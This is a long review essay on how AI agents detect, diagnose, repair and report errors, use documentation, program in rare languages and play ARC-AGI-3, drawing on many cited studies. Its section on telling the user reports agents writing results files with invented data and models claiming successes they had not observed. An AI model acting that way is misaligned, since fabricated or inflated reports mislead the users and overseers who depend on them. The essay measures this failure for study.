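Woo and colleagues tested how 13 open models respond to errors. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 3 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers settled on their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, but publicly registered only part of the plan.

In the first experiment, eight of the models looked up information such as flight times, parcels and restaurant menus with simulated tools. The researchers wrote 60 scenarios, gave each one a transient, a fixable and an unrecoverable error in turn, and recorded the model's next action. In the ordinary layout, the error stayed in the message that returns the tool's result. In an alternative layout, the researchers deleted the failed call and its result and described the failure in a note at the end of the user's request. Neither layout included any advice. For five of the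 models, the rates of correct action changed as follows from the ordinary layout to the note:

| Model | Repeats the call after a transient error | Corrects the call after a fixable error | Stops after an unrecoverable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 100% | 2% → 95% | 100% → 60% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% → 95% | 80% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% → 100% | 38% → 87% | 100% → 100% |
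| Qwen3-32B | 32% → 92% | 23% → 98% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% → 100% | 98% → 92% | 2% → 0% |

With the ordinary layout, seven of the eight models repeated the call after at most 42% of transient errors. These seven stopped after every unrecoverable error, but that is less impressive given how often they failed to retry. A model that gave up after every failure would score almost the same as Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, could tell a call that needed repeating from one that needed correcting, but it almost never stopped.

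The improvement with the note also needs careful interpretation, because a model could "repeat" a call after a transient error without diagnosing anything. Once the failed call is gone from the history, the model sees the user's original request again and would make the call anyway. This can't explain Gemma's results, though, because Gemma also corrected every fixable call and stopped after every unrecoverable error. It could evidently distinguish the three kinds of error from the error text alone. With the ordinary layout, it had much the same information but repeated only 12% of the calls it should have repeated.

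Explicit advice didn't always help either. The researchers added a sentence to the tool's message saying the failure was temporary and that retrying the same call should succeed. Qwen3.5-9B then repeated the call in 97% of cases, up from 30%, but Qwen3-8B went only from 0% to 8%. The equivalent sentence for fixable errors took Qwen3-8B from 2% to 100%, so it didn't ignore all advice.

Llama's failure to stop depended on the order of the conversation. When the researchers deleted the failed call, Llama-3.1-8B didn't stop in any of 60 cases, even when they added "Do not call any tool again." When they kept the failed call and put a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases in the ordinary layout, in 2% when a note with advice replaced the failed call, and in 100% when the note followed the failed call.

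*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) separated the effect of an error's meaning from the effect of having the failed call in the context. It tested six much smaller models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Recording a failed call and its error in the context made the models more likely to write the same call again. The call's probability among four candidate actions rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of this increase remained when Gumaan replaced the error with an acknowledgement that gave no hint of success or failure. The presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect, so these models were mostly copying the earlier call.

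When Woo and colleagues applied a version of Gumaan's measure to their larger models, a recorded failure usually made the model less likely to repeat the failed call, and made repetition more likely in only about 12% of cases. Larger models therefore seem to have mostly lost the tendency to copy failed calls. They may now avoid them too much, because although avoiding a failed call makes sense when the error is fixable, the same call should be retried after a transient error.

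These results suggest that the models can diagnose errors to some extent, but that cues unrelated to the fault strongly influence whether they act on the diagnosis. A technician who knows that a server is briefly overloaded will try again whether the error message appeared on a screen or in an email, but a similar difference could reverse a model's decision. This matters for the argument that troubleshooting routines are general, because a routine that depends on the conversation's layout could fail when a developer changes the harness, the software that passes observations to the model. It also makes tests of troubleshooting harder to interpret, since a poor score may reflect the layout as much as the model.

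Woo and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, inserting the three kinds of error at 30 points in six recorded sessions of a coding agent. With the ordinary layout, the two Qwen3.6 models they tested chose the right action in about 21% and 23% of cases. Keeping the failed call and adding a note with advice raised this to 56% and 58%. On ToolMaze, software that automatically added such notes raised the pass rate on transient faults from 2.7% to 28.3% for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and from 45% to 55% for two larger models. Supplying the exact kind of every fault improved results on explicit errors by another 17 to 19 points, even when this information was inside the tool's message, the less effective position. Better classification therefore helped at least as much as better layout. On another benchmark, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the notes made no measurable difference,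 possibly because each one affects a single decision and the benchmark scores the final state of a long task.

### Retrying in newer models

None of the 13 models was at the frontier in 2026, and stronger models seem to be much better at simple retries. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), agents completed 99% of tasks in which the failed request had demonstrably never run. But that figure covers the whole task, while Woo and colleagues scored only the next action. They would count an agent that hesitated once and then retried as a failure, while the 2026 paper would count it as a success.

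*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tested agents that had to work out which tool did what while 15% of their actions timed out at random. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the action immediately after 71.8% of timeouts and eventually after 78.7%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro eventually repeated it after 58.6% and 59.4%, while the small open model GPT-OSS 20B never did so immediately. A timeout was harder to interpret here than in a flight search, because the agent could take it as a sign that it had misunderstood the tool. When the benchmark added further difficulties, including tools whose behaviour changed over time, GPT-5.4's eventual retry rate fell to 43.6%. An agent in this setting needs some idea of how the tools work to decide whether to retry, so the decision depends partly on the fluid adaptation that a routine was supposed to make unnecessary.

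### How often agents recover by themselves

Experiments with planted errors show which action an agent chooses, but not how often it recovers from errors in ordinary use. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents using desktop programs and websites. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. The resulting dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,403 errors, of which the agents corrected 725, or 52%, without outside help.

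ReInBench counts many errors that produce no error message. In one run, an agent searching for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognized the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's page three steps after that. Going back and forth between two product pages without learning anything also counts as an error.

| Model | Setting | Runs | Errors | Recovered | Unresolved errors per run |
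|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 268 (45.6%) | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 226 (65.9%) | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 165 (60.9%) | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 66 (32.8%) | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and corrected a larger share of them. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, the recovery rates were 64.4% for Sonnet 4.5, 52.7% for Kimi and 43.8% for Claude 3.7, so different tasks don't explain Sonnet 4.5's higher recovery rate over Claude 3.7. Kimi recovered from a smaller share of its errors than Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer unresolved per run because it made fewer errors. GPT-5's low recovery rate isn't comparable with the others because GPT-5 worked on different tasks through different software, and its recordings had no screenshots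 to help the annotators confirm a recovery.

The four models tested in ReInBench all have successors by late 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much older than the other three, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. ReInBench is therefore better evidence of how recovery works than of how often current agents recover.

When agents recovered, they usually did so quickly. The median time from error to recovery was two steps on the desktop, where the slowest recovery took 78, and three on the web, where the slowest took 48. These times leave out errors that agents never fixed, so a typical error may last longer. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the annotators found no point at which the agent recognized the error. An agent can sometimes escape a mistake just by continuing with the task, without going through the sequence of noticing, classifying and repairing it.

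Duan and colleagues also asked whether recovering from one error helps with the next. They paired each recovered error with every later error in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. Agents recovered from the later error in 76.0% of the 200 pairs where both errors were the same type, and in 47.5% of the 413 pairs where the types differed. The researchers suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the earlier recovery. If so, this would be a modest form of learning within a session and would fit the idea that what an agent learns from one obstacle carries over mainly to close variants.

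But the comparison can't distinguish learning from errors that were easy to fix anyway. An agent that has already recovered from typing in the wrong field probably finds that kind of mistake easy to fix, so it would likely fix the next one even if it had learned nothing. Duan and colleagues report that the later recovery took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of same-type pairs, compared with 52.5% of different-type pairs. Ties count as "no more steps", and they must be common when the median recovery takes two steps, so the figure would be above 50% even without any learning. A better test would plant the earlier error for only one of two copies of the agent, then plant the same later error for both.

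Recovery was also correlated with task completion. Among the 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. The correlation is probably due in part to easy tasks, which make both recovery and completion more likely. Partial recovery was no better than none, which would make sense if one unresolved error is often enough to make a task fail.

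### Noticing, locating and repairing

Studies of newer models report less encouraging results for errors that have already done some damage. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected failed runs of six agents on long desktop tasks and identified the decision that caused each failure. They then restarted the agents at points 0 to 25 steps after that decision, without warning them that anything was wrong. Depending on the restart point, GPT 5.5 recognized the problem in 16% to 32% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 19% to 44% and Kimi-K3 in 8% to 19%. GPT 5.5 completed more tasks than the other agents, but even with three attempts at each task, it completed at most 25.5% of them.

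This doesn't mean that newer models recover less often than those in ReInBench. Hu and colleagues started only from runs that had failed, so their test included almost no errors that the agents had fixed the first time. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) has no such filter and reports higher recovery rates. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 48 of 105 planning episodes in which its code had caused an error, and Gemini 4 Argon completed 16 of 28. These errors were mostly explicit, such as malformed code, and the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

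In the tests by Hu and colleagues, recognizing an error did little to help agents complete the task. They succeeded in 15.6% of the runs where they recognized the error and 12.2% of the runs where they didn't. They often identified a problem but left the damaged files or records as they were, or repaired only some of the consequences.

One reason may be that agents don't know where the error began. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested how well six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could find the step where a recorded run went wrong. Accuracy reached 63.2% on short scientific tasks but only 26.8% on long software tasks.

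Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, tested this explanation more directly by giving agents progressively more help. They took 129 situations in which an agent had made an error, in simulated customer service, a benchmark of tool use over several requests, and a set of personal apps. Twelve models then took over from those situations. The researchers gave them either no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or an explanation with a repair plan. Across all the models, the number of runs in which the agent corrected the error was:

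| Help | Corrected, out of 1,437 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| Notice of an error | 33 |
| Location of the error | 33 |
| Repair plan | 151 |

Most of these models, then, lacked more than the ability to notice or locate the error. Even after reading which action had been wrong, they could fail to work out how to undo it, or not try. The absolute numbers understate the models' ability, because no fix was possible in 15 of the situations and the researchers knew of none in another 57. But even in situations where the researchers had carried out a working fix themselves, nine of the twelve models corrected nothing without a plan.

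In the customer service tasks, the strongest model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 24% of the errors without help, 29% with a notice, 37% with the location and 42% with a plan. It could evidently work out some of the repair from a partial diagnosis, which the other eleven models never did in these tasks. Across all situations, it corrected the error and met the study's other requirements, including finishing the task, in 16% of runs without help and 27% with a plan.

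### Checking the result and telling the user

After a repair, an agent should check that the fault is gone and that the repair caused no new one. Finishing the task is not a reliable check. In the personal apps, Dokme and colleagues found that 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test had left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. In the benchmark of tool use over several requests, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected the error with the help of a plan later undid the correction.

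An agent that finds a fault it can't repair should report it to the user. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks that depended on a data service, which they set to refuse access every time. Running on Qwen3-8B, the agent made an average of 7.7 requests, told the user about the problem in 67% of runs and wrote a results file with invented data in 33%. On Qwen3-32B, the figures were 3.8 requests, 50% and 50%. When the researchers' software added a note that retrying couldn't fix the error, in all 12 runs the agent made one request, reported the problem and wrote no file. The test had only six tasks per model, but *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem across six models and 3,600 responses. Models claimed a success they hadn't observed in 22.8% of responses under ordinary instructions and 0.8% under stricter instructions about evidence.

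## Consulting documentation and searching for another route

When an agent can't work out a fix by itself, it can look for one that somebody else has found. Suppose the map program's file of unlabelled numbers did have a manual. The agent could then read what each number does and edit one line, without inferring the rule. Because the manual's author has already formed the abstraction, the agent can solve an unfamiliar problem by following instructions.

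Documentation is therefore probably the best case for the premise that routines require no new abstraction. But the agent has to find the right page and then act on it, and the page may describe something entirely new to the agent. An agent can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

### From a problem to an instruction

Suppose the program runs without errors but places every road on the converted map about 100 metres from its true position, because it assumed a modern datum and the old survey used a different one. A datum is the model of the Earth's shape and position that a map's coordinates depend on.

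The agent first has to recognize what it is missing. If it mistakes the shift for a rounding error, it may start rewriting the program's arithmetic when it only needed to change a setting.

The agent then has to form a query. Searching for "converted map shifted 100 metres" might find the right page, but a search that includes "datum" is much more likely to. An agent can fail here because it describes the symptom in words the documentation doesn't use. What it learned in pretraining therefore matters even when the answer wasn't in the training text.

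The search may return a manual for an older version, a forum answer about another program with the same name, and a page that is wrong. The agent can compare version numbers, but the best check is often to try the instruction on one map.

Finally, the agent has to apply the page to its own case. The instruction might be to enter the code for the datum printed in the map's margin. The agent then has to read the margin, match an old name to a modern code, and notice if two of the sheets come from a different survey.

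The agent rarely needs a new abstraction to find the page, because it can usually describe the problem with concepts it already has. It may need one to use the page, though, if the manual only shows example settings and the maps they produce, because the agent then has to infer the rule itself. If the manual states the rule, the agent only has to deduce what the rule implies for this map. A reference manual for a programming language is harder to classify, because it can state every rule without explaining how to combine them into a working program.

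### When the first route is closed

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can find another way to a goal when a tool stops working. They turned a collection of database queries into 4,450 functions and wrote a test set of 830 questions. The agent had a search tool for finding functions and wrote code to call them.

Every question had at least two separate solutions. For instance, an agent could list the singers who are older than average by calling one function that returns them directly, or by getting the average age from one function and passing it to another that lists singers above a given age. In the difficult condition, the software disabled the first function the agent tried but left another solution available. The agent received a message that the function was unavailable and that it should try a different one.

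| Model | Correct, all functions working | Correct, first function disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

The agents didn't have to classify the error, since the error message included the next step. They mostly failed at searching. In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the search results. In another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the agent never used it. These percentages don't isolate the effect of the disabled function, because they include questions the agents would have failed anyway.

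A second experiment removed the search tool and put the functions in the prompt. When the prompt held only the three relevant functions, disabling one barely affected Qwen 2.5. With 81 functions, Qwen scored below 40%. Gemini's failures rose from 211 with three functions to 510 with 81. Failures where it never picked the right function rose from about 69 to 280, while failures where it picked the right function but couldn't use it properly rose only from about 108 to 151. With the long list, Gemini evidently had more trouble choosing the right function than using it.

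An agent should also recognize when there is no other route. When Wang and colleagues supplied only irrelevant functions, Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily, but Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying. Some questions were also ambiguous. When a function was disabled, adding clarifying information raised Qwen's score from 35.3% to 47.7% but slightly lowered Llama's, from 38.9% to 36.5%.

These models are now about two years old, and the researchers did only preliminary experiments with reasoning models because of the cost, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. The finding that searching was the main difficulty may also be out of date, because developers can train a model specifically to search.

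### What reinforcement learning on search teaches

In *Search-R1* (2025), a model can pause its reasoning to query a search engine, read the results and continue, and it can do this several times. The search engine is part of the training environment. *Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2* (2025), a survey of such systems, describes the training as teaching the model when to search and what to search for. *ReSearch* (2025) uses GRPO for the same purpose, without giving the model examples of reasoning to imitate.

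Suppose a question asks where the director of a certain film was born. An agent can search for the whole question at once, or it can look up the director's name and then search for that person's birthplace. If rollouts that search in stages succeed more often, training makes searching in stages more likely.

*Search-R1* reports average relative improvements of 41% and 20% for two models over retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages and adds them to the prompt. A 41% relative improvement would raise a score of 30% to about 42%. Both approaches used the same retrieval model and training data, so a better search engine can't explain the gains.

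These results come from question-answering tests, where a page often states the fact the model needs. The reward can teach a model to split up a question and to search again after a poor result, but it gives much less practice in acting on a page about an unfamiliar system. Even the improvement in searching may be mostly a gain in reliability, as it seemed to be for Zhai and colleagues' search-trained agent.

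### Learning new rules from supplied text

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to search by putting everything the model needs in the prompt. Experts wrote 500 contexts, averaging about 10,400 tokens, that contain material the models were unlikely to know. They invented some of it, such as the legal system of a fictional country, created some by altering existing facts and documents, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. In a check without the contexts, the success rate was below 1%, so the tasks do depend on them.

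The ten models, all from 2025, solved an average of 17.2% of the 1,899 tasks. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. Wizwand's *CL-Bench* page, which collects published results, lists a best overall score of 25.8%, but an aggregator's figure is weak evidence about the newest models.

The scoring may make the models look worse than they are. Tasks average about 17 yes-or-no requirements, and an answer has to meet all of them. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 17 requirements would solve only about 24% of the tasks (0.92^17). Real mistakes tend to cluster, so this is only an illustration, but a score of 24% doesn't mean the model learned almost nothing from the text.

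In one task, a user wanted a drone to deliver hazardous material urgently in gusting wind, and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a function called force_launch_override(). The supplied manual contained no such function. Gemini 3 Pro consulted the manual and correctly refused to use the function, but it failed to apply the manual to the case. Its alternative plan omitted the documented function for requesting airspace clearance, and it never filled in the drone's number or the destination.

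That kind of failure was common. Dou and colleagues report that 55% to 66% of failed answers ignored relevant parts of the context, depending on the model, and 60% to 66% misused something in it. Many did both. Models with higher scores tended to ignore less of the context but misused it about as often as the others. Between 33% and 46% of failures also involved the wrong format, which has little to do with understanding new rules.

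The missing information was usually available. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the benchmark's requirements to the task or its context and found that 71.6% were stated explicitly. Only 0.4% could not be derived from the context, and most of the rest were too short to judge. Yet twelve methods for helping models use the context produced limited gains over giving them all of it.

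The CL-bench tasks most relevant to abstraction require a model to find a pattern in data or work inside a simulated environment. The models solved about 12% of these, roughly six percentage points less than in the categories where the context states the rules. Dou and colleagues conclude that inducing rules is harder than applying them.

The comparison is less clear than it sounds. On experimental data, GPT-5.1 scored 31.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.9%, both better than their overall results. The low average comes from observational records and simulations. The contexts in this category are also the longest, averaging 16,700 tokens, and the models did worse with longer inputs of every kind, so length could account for some of the gap.

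Some stated rules are also harder to apply than others. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved looking up and applying legal provisions, but most scored below 15% on tasks that used an unfamiliar mathematical system. The context contained the rules in both cases, but the mathematical tasks presumably required longer chains of deduction. A model can therefore be bad at using a new page of documentation even when the page requires no new abstraction.

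*CLBench-V*, a version with images, scores some of these abilities separately. The highest overall score among six models was 0.2847. InternVL3.5-30B-A3B was best at learning new knowledge, and Qwen3.5-Plus was best at applying new information.

### Programming in rarely used languages

Rare programming languages also test whether a model can act on documentation, and a computer can check the result. Brainfuck has eight commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and raise or lower the number in a cell by one. To print the letter K, a program has to get a cell to 75. The rules fit on a page, but even sorting a short list takes a long and fragile program.

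In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (2025), later retitled *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues gave six models the full rules and explained examples for two programming languages, Brainfuck and Befunge. In Befunge, execution moves around a two-dimensional grid. With ten examples, GPT-4o printed two-letter words in Brainfuck correctly 13% of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did so 65% of the time. But o1 sorted five elements correctly in only 1% of cases, and the other models never did.

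In Befunge, the examples helped a lot with printing, where GPT-4o reached 100% and the other five models reached between 72% and 94%. None of the six could write a program for factorials, and only one had any success with Fibonacci numbers, at 2%. A model can print a new word by changing the letters in an example, but it can't produce a factorial program that way.

Han and colleagues argue that pretraining on text ties a model's reasoning to the material it learned from, and they propose using reinforcement learning from the start. Their language tests don't directly support this proposal. The best model, o1, had received reinforcement learning after ordinary pretraining, so its results fit at least as well with keeping that order and doing more reinforcement learning.

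Similarity to a known language seems to help. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* reports that models with documentation and a few examples can write some correct programs in four other rare languages, though far fewer than in common ones. In Pyth, one of the four, examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) attribute this gain to Pyth's resemblance to Python.

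Sharma and Chopra chose five rare languages without that resemblance and wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classical algorithms. The best models solved all 80 in Python. When the prompt included a rare language's documentation, no model scored above 11.2% in any of the five, even with five rounds of feedback from an interpreter, the software that runs the program. Providing three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

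The errors differed between languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge, GPT-5.4 usually wrote valid code, and 35% to 60% of its attempts ran but produced the wrong output. In Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, and in two other very rare languages, 70% to 100% of attempts failed before the program could start because the model broke the grammar, even though its prompt included it.

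Those scores were badly out of date within three months. In June 2026, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra) tested six agents on the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could edit files, run programs as often as they liked and reuse earlier work. They had three chances to submit each solution.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Brainfuck | Average of four rare languages |
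|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 78.2% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

The agents look nearly equal on SWE-bench, which uses familiar programming languages, but differ widely on rare ones. Testing troubleshooting only on ordinary software could therefore hide most of the difference between them.

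In Brainfuck and Befunge, the two strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the code instead of writing it directly, a method called metaprogramming. On one problem, Opus 4.6 submitted a handwritten Brainfuck program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose output was 24,500 bytes long and passed every test. In Python it could name memory cells and reuse code, so it no longer had to track every pointer movement.

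GPT-5.4's results give an estimate of how much each change mattered. In March, with documentation and limited feedback, it solved 5 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. As an agent, it solved 29 when forbidden to use generators and 79 when allowed to use them. An interpreter alone wasn't enough, since the EsoLang-Bench website had earlier listed a best Brainfuck score of 13.8% for agents with interpreters, although those agents may have run on different models.

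Sharma and colleagues then gave the method to three weaker agents as written advice. The advice was to build a generator from reusable parts, test the output and repair the generator instead of the generated code. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both with and without the advice. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8, and Haiku 4.5 from 4 to 3. When the researchers also supplied a small library of working Python parts, Sonnet solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53, but Haiku solved only 7.

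This is the clearest evidence that finding a page and acting on it are separate abilities. The agents didn't need to search for the advice, but they couldn't carry out the working method it described. The library helped by doing part of the work for them, so Sonnet's improvement doesn't show that Sonnet had learned to do that part.

It is less clear whether the strong agents needed a new abstraction. Generating code with another program is a decades-old technique, and they may have recalled it from training. They still had to work out which parts were useful in the target language, such as a dependable way to handle negative numbers, and those parts had to work on problems they hadn't reached yet. Such parts fit the definition of an abstraction reasonably well. Sharma and colleagues also found that Opus solved the first 20 problems in each of Brainfuck and Befunge with fewer output tokens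 than Sonnet, apparently because it found a reusable method earlier and then needed fewer tokens for later problems.

But these languages, though rare, are not new. Sharma and Chopra counted 2,028 public code repositories labelled as Brainfuck, and some may contain the tricks that Opus seemed to invent. Repeating the June experiment with a language created for the test would help distinguish recall from discovery.

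## Testing hypotheses without instructions or error messages

Even if the map program has no manual and shows no error, the agent can experiment with the settings file. Guessing, testing and revising take the same steps whatever the numbers in the file mean, so training could make them a habit. In the bandit experiment, training similarly taught the network to pull the informative arm first. But the agent still has to think of the guesses, and the right one may involve an idea it has never connected with settings files.

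Suppose the agent can think of 16 equally likely explanations, and each well-chosen edit rules out half of those that remain. Four edits then leave only one. A list of 32 would take one more edit, so an agent with a good procedure can consider many explanations without making many more edits. But if the true explanation isn't on the list, the edits will either rule out everything or leave a wrong explanation that happens to fit. Bayes' rule doesn't solve this problem, because it multiplies each explanation's probability by how well that explanation predicted the result, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero.

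A missing idea can also lead to the wrong experiments. An agent that assumes each number acts alone will change them one at a time and may never discover that the third number matters only when the fifth is negative. Similarly, an agent that plans its moves using its current model of a game won't plan a test of any mechanism the model can't represent. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a game-playing system that tries to address this problem by giving priority to exploring where its concepts seem to be wrong. That is also a procedure, so procedure and content aren't perfectly separate, but an agent can be good at one and bad at the other.

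### A benchmark with nothing to look up

In ARC-AGI-3, a player can do little except experiment. The ARC Prize Foundation built 135 small games for the benchmark. It published 25, keeps 55 semi-private for testing commercial models, and reserves the other 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanisms.

In the games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. A model is told how to reply, that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but it has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning.

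Reading error messages, consulting documentation and searching are no use here. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognizable pictures, and tried to make every game unlike existing video games and unlike the others. A pointless move produces another picture with no explanation. The player has to consider whether the move did nothing, did something it failed to notice, or would work somewhere else. Random moves seldom help, except on the deliberately easy first levels. The designers set a limit of one success in 10,000 tries for random play.

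The games do assume some basic concepts. Players need to recognize objects that persist and collide, simple geometry such as symmetry, everyday physics such as gravity, and things that pursue goals. Later levels combine new mechanisms with earlier ones, so a player benefits from understanding the first level as well as completing it.

The benchmark rewards players for learning from few actions. For each completed level, the basic formula is:

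score = (baseline actions ÷ player's actions)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. The foundation normally stops an agent at five times the baseline, where finishing the level would earn 4%. Each level is weighted by its number, so the third counts three times as much as the first. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. In terms of Chollet's definition of intelligence, the score measures the player's experience with the game but not the player's priors.

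The baseline comes from tests with members of the public in San Francisco. At least ten people tried each public game, and each person played it only once, with the same information as the models. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Because it excludes everyone who got stuck, it is a stricter standard than a typical participant's performance.

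The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people completed each one. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the results for the 25 public games add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players who tried r11l completed it, but only two of 14 completed bp35.

### When testing guesses was not enough

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In May, ARC Prize examined 160 recorded runs in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* to see why two newer models did no better. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. If each game had six levels, a player could score 0.43% by completing only the first level of five of the 55 games at the baseline pace.

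The ARC Prize team wrote out a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' written reasoning. A person then checked the findings. The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out how it fitted into the game. In cd82, for example, Opus had identified by step 4 that one key rotated a container and by step 6 that another applied paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container the right way and then dip it to reproduce the target picture. It scored 0% on this game, which eight of 11 people completed.

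The models also mistook games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, which involves key combinations, for the ball game Breakout, and it interpreted others as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. The model based its theory of the whole game on a superficial resemblance, then used its moves to test that theory.

The third failure was to complete a level without learning how the game worked, as Opus did in ka59. This game has two characters and two target outlines. Opus wrongly decided that a click teleported the active character, but it could still complete the first level despite this mistake, and did so in 37 actions. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, which Opus's theory didn't cover. Opus kept the theory, extended it to "click each target to fill it", and never recovered.

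Opus's score for ka59 was 2.04%. The first of the game's seven levels is worth 1/28 of the total, or 3.57%, so Opus earned about 57% of the credit for that level. This implies a baseline of about 28 actions. Three of the ten people who tried ka59 didn't complete the first level, and another two got no further than Opus. A wrong theory therefore did fairly well at first, which is partly why it was hard to abandon.

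Completing the first level of ka59 was a poor test of Opus's theory that a click teleported the character, because clicking the targets would have worked whether or not the theory was true. The success therefore gave no reason to favor the theory over the alternative. Opus could have clicked on an empty cell far from the character, which would have moved the character there if the theory was right. Opus's mistake was not only to hold a wrong theory but also to test it badly.

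In other games, a model found the right idea but didn't stick with it. Opus found a rotate-then-place move in cn04 at step 23, but then tried to make the shapes overlap completely, which wasn't the goal. In ar25, it recognized at step 4 that movements were mirrored and discovered at step 227 that the mirror's axis could move, but then invented rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 also identified the mirror effect in ar25, but kept going back to guesses that it was playing some other game. According to ARC Prize, Opus confidently adopted a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 failed to settle on any theory.

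Both models evidently made and tested guesses without building a correct world model, an agent's working account of how an environment responds to its actions. The diagnosis is less certain for GPT-5.5 than for Opus because GPT-5.5's reasoning wasn't available from the standard runs. The team instead used runs in a separate "analysis mode" that prompted the model to describe its thinking more explicitly.

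### What an agent remembers between moves

GPT-5.5's indecision may also have had a simpler cause. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the official harness discarded its models' private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

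The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 grids. An agent could therefore lose the result of an early experiment before it finished the first level. To propose, test and revise hypotheses, an agent has to remember which guesses have failed, and good troubleshooting habits can't make up for losing that information.

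OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning between actions and the other, called compaction, to summarize the conversation when it became too long. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI ran these tests and has an interest in a higher score, but the large improvement from changing only the memory makes it risky to treat a low score as a measure of reasoning. ARC Prize describes GPT-5.5 repeatedly reopening the question of what game it was playing, which one would also expect from a model that no longer has its reasons for settling the question earlier. Lost memory explains Opus's persistence with its theory in ka59 less naturally, although an agent that loses the evidence against a theory could also keep that theory for too long.

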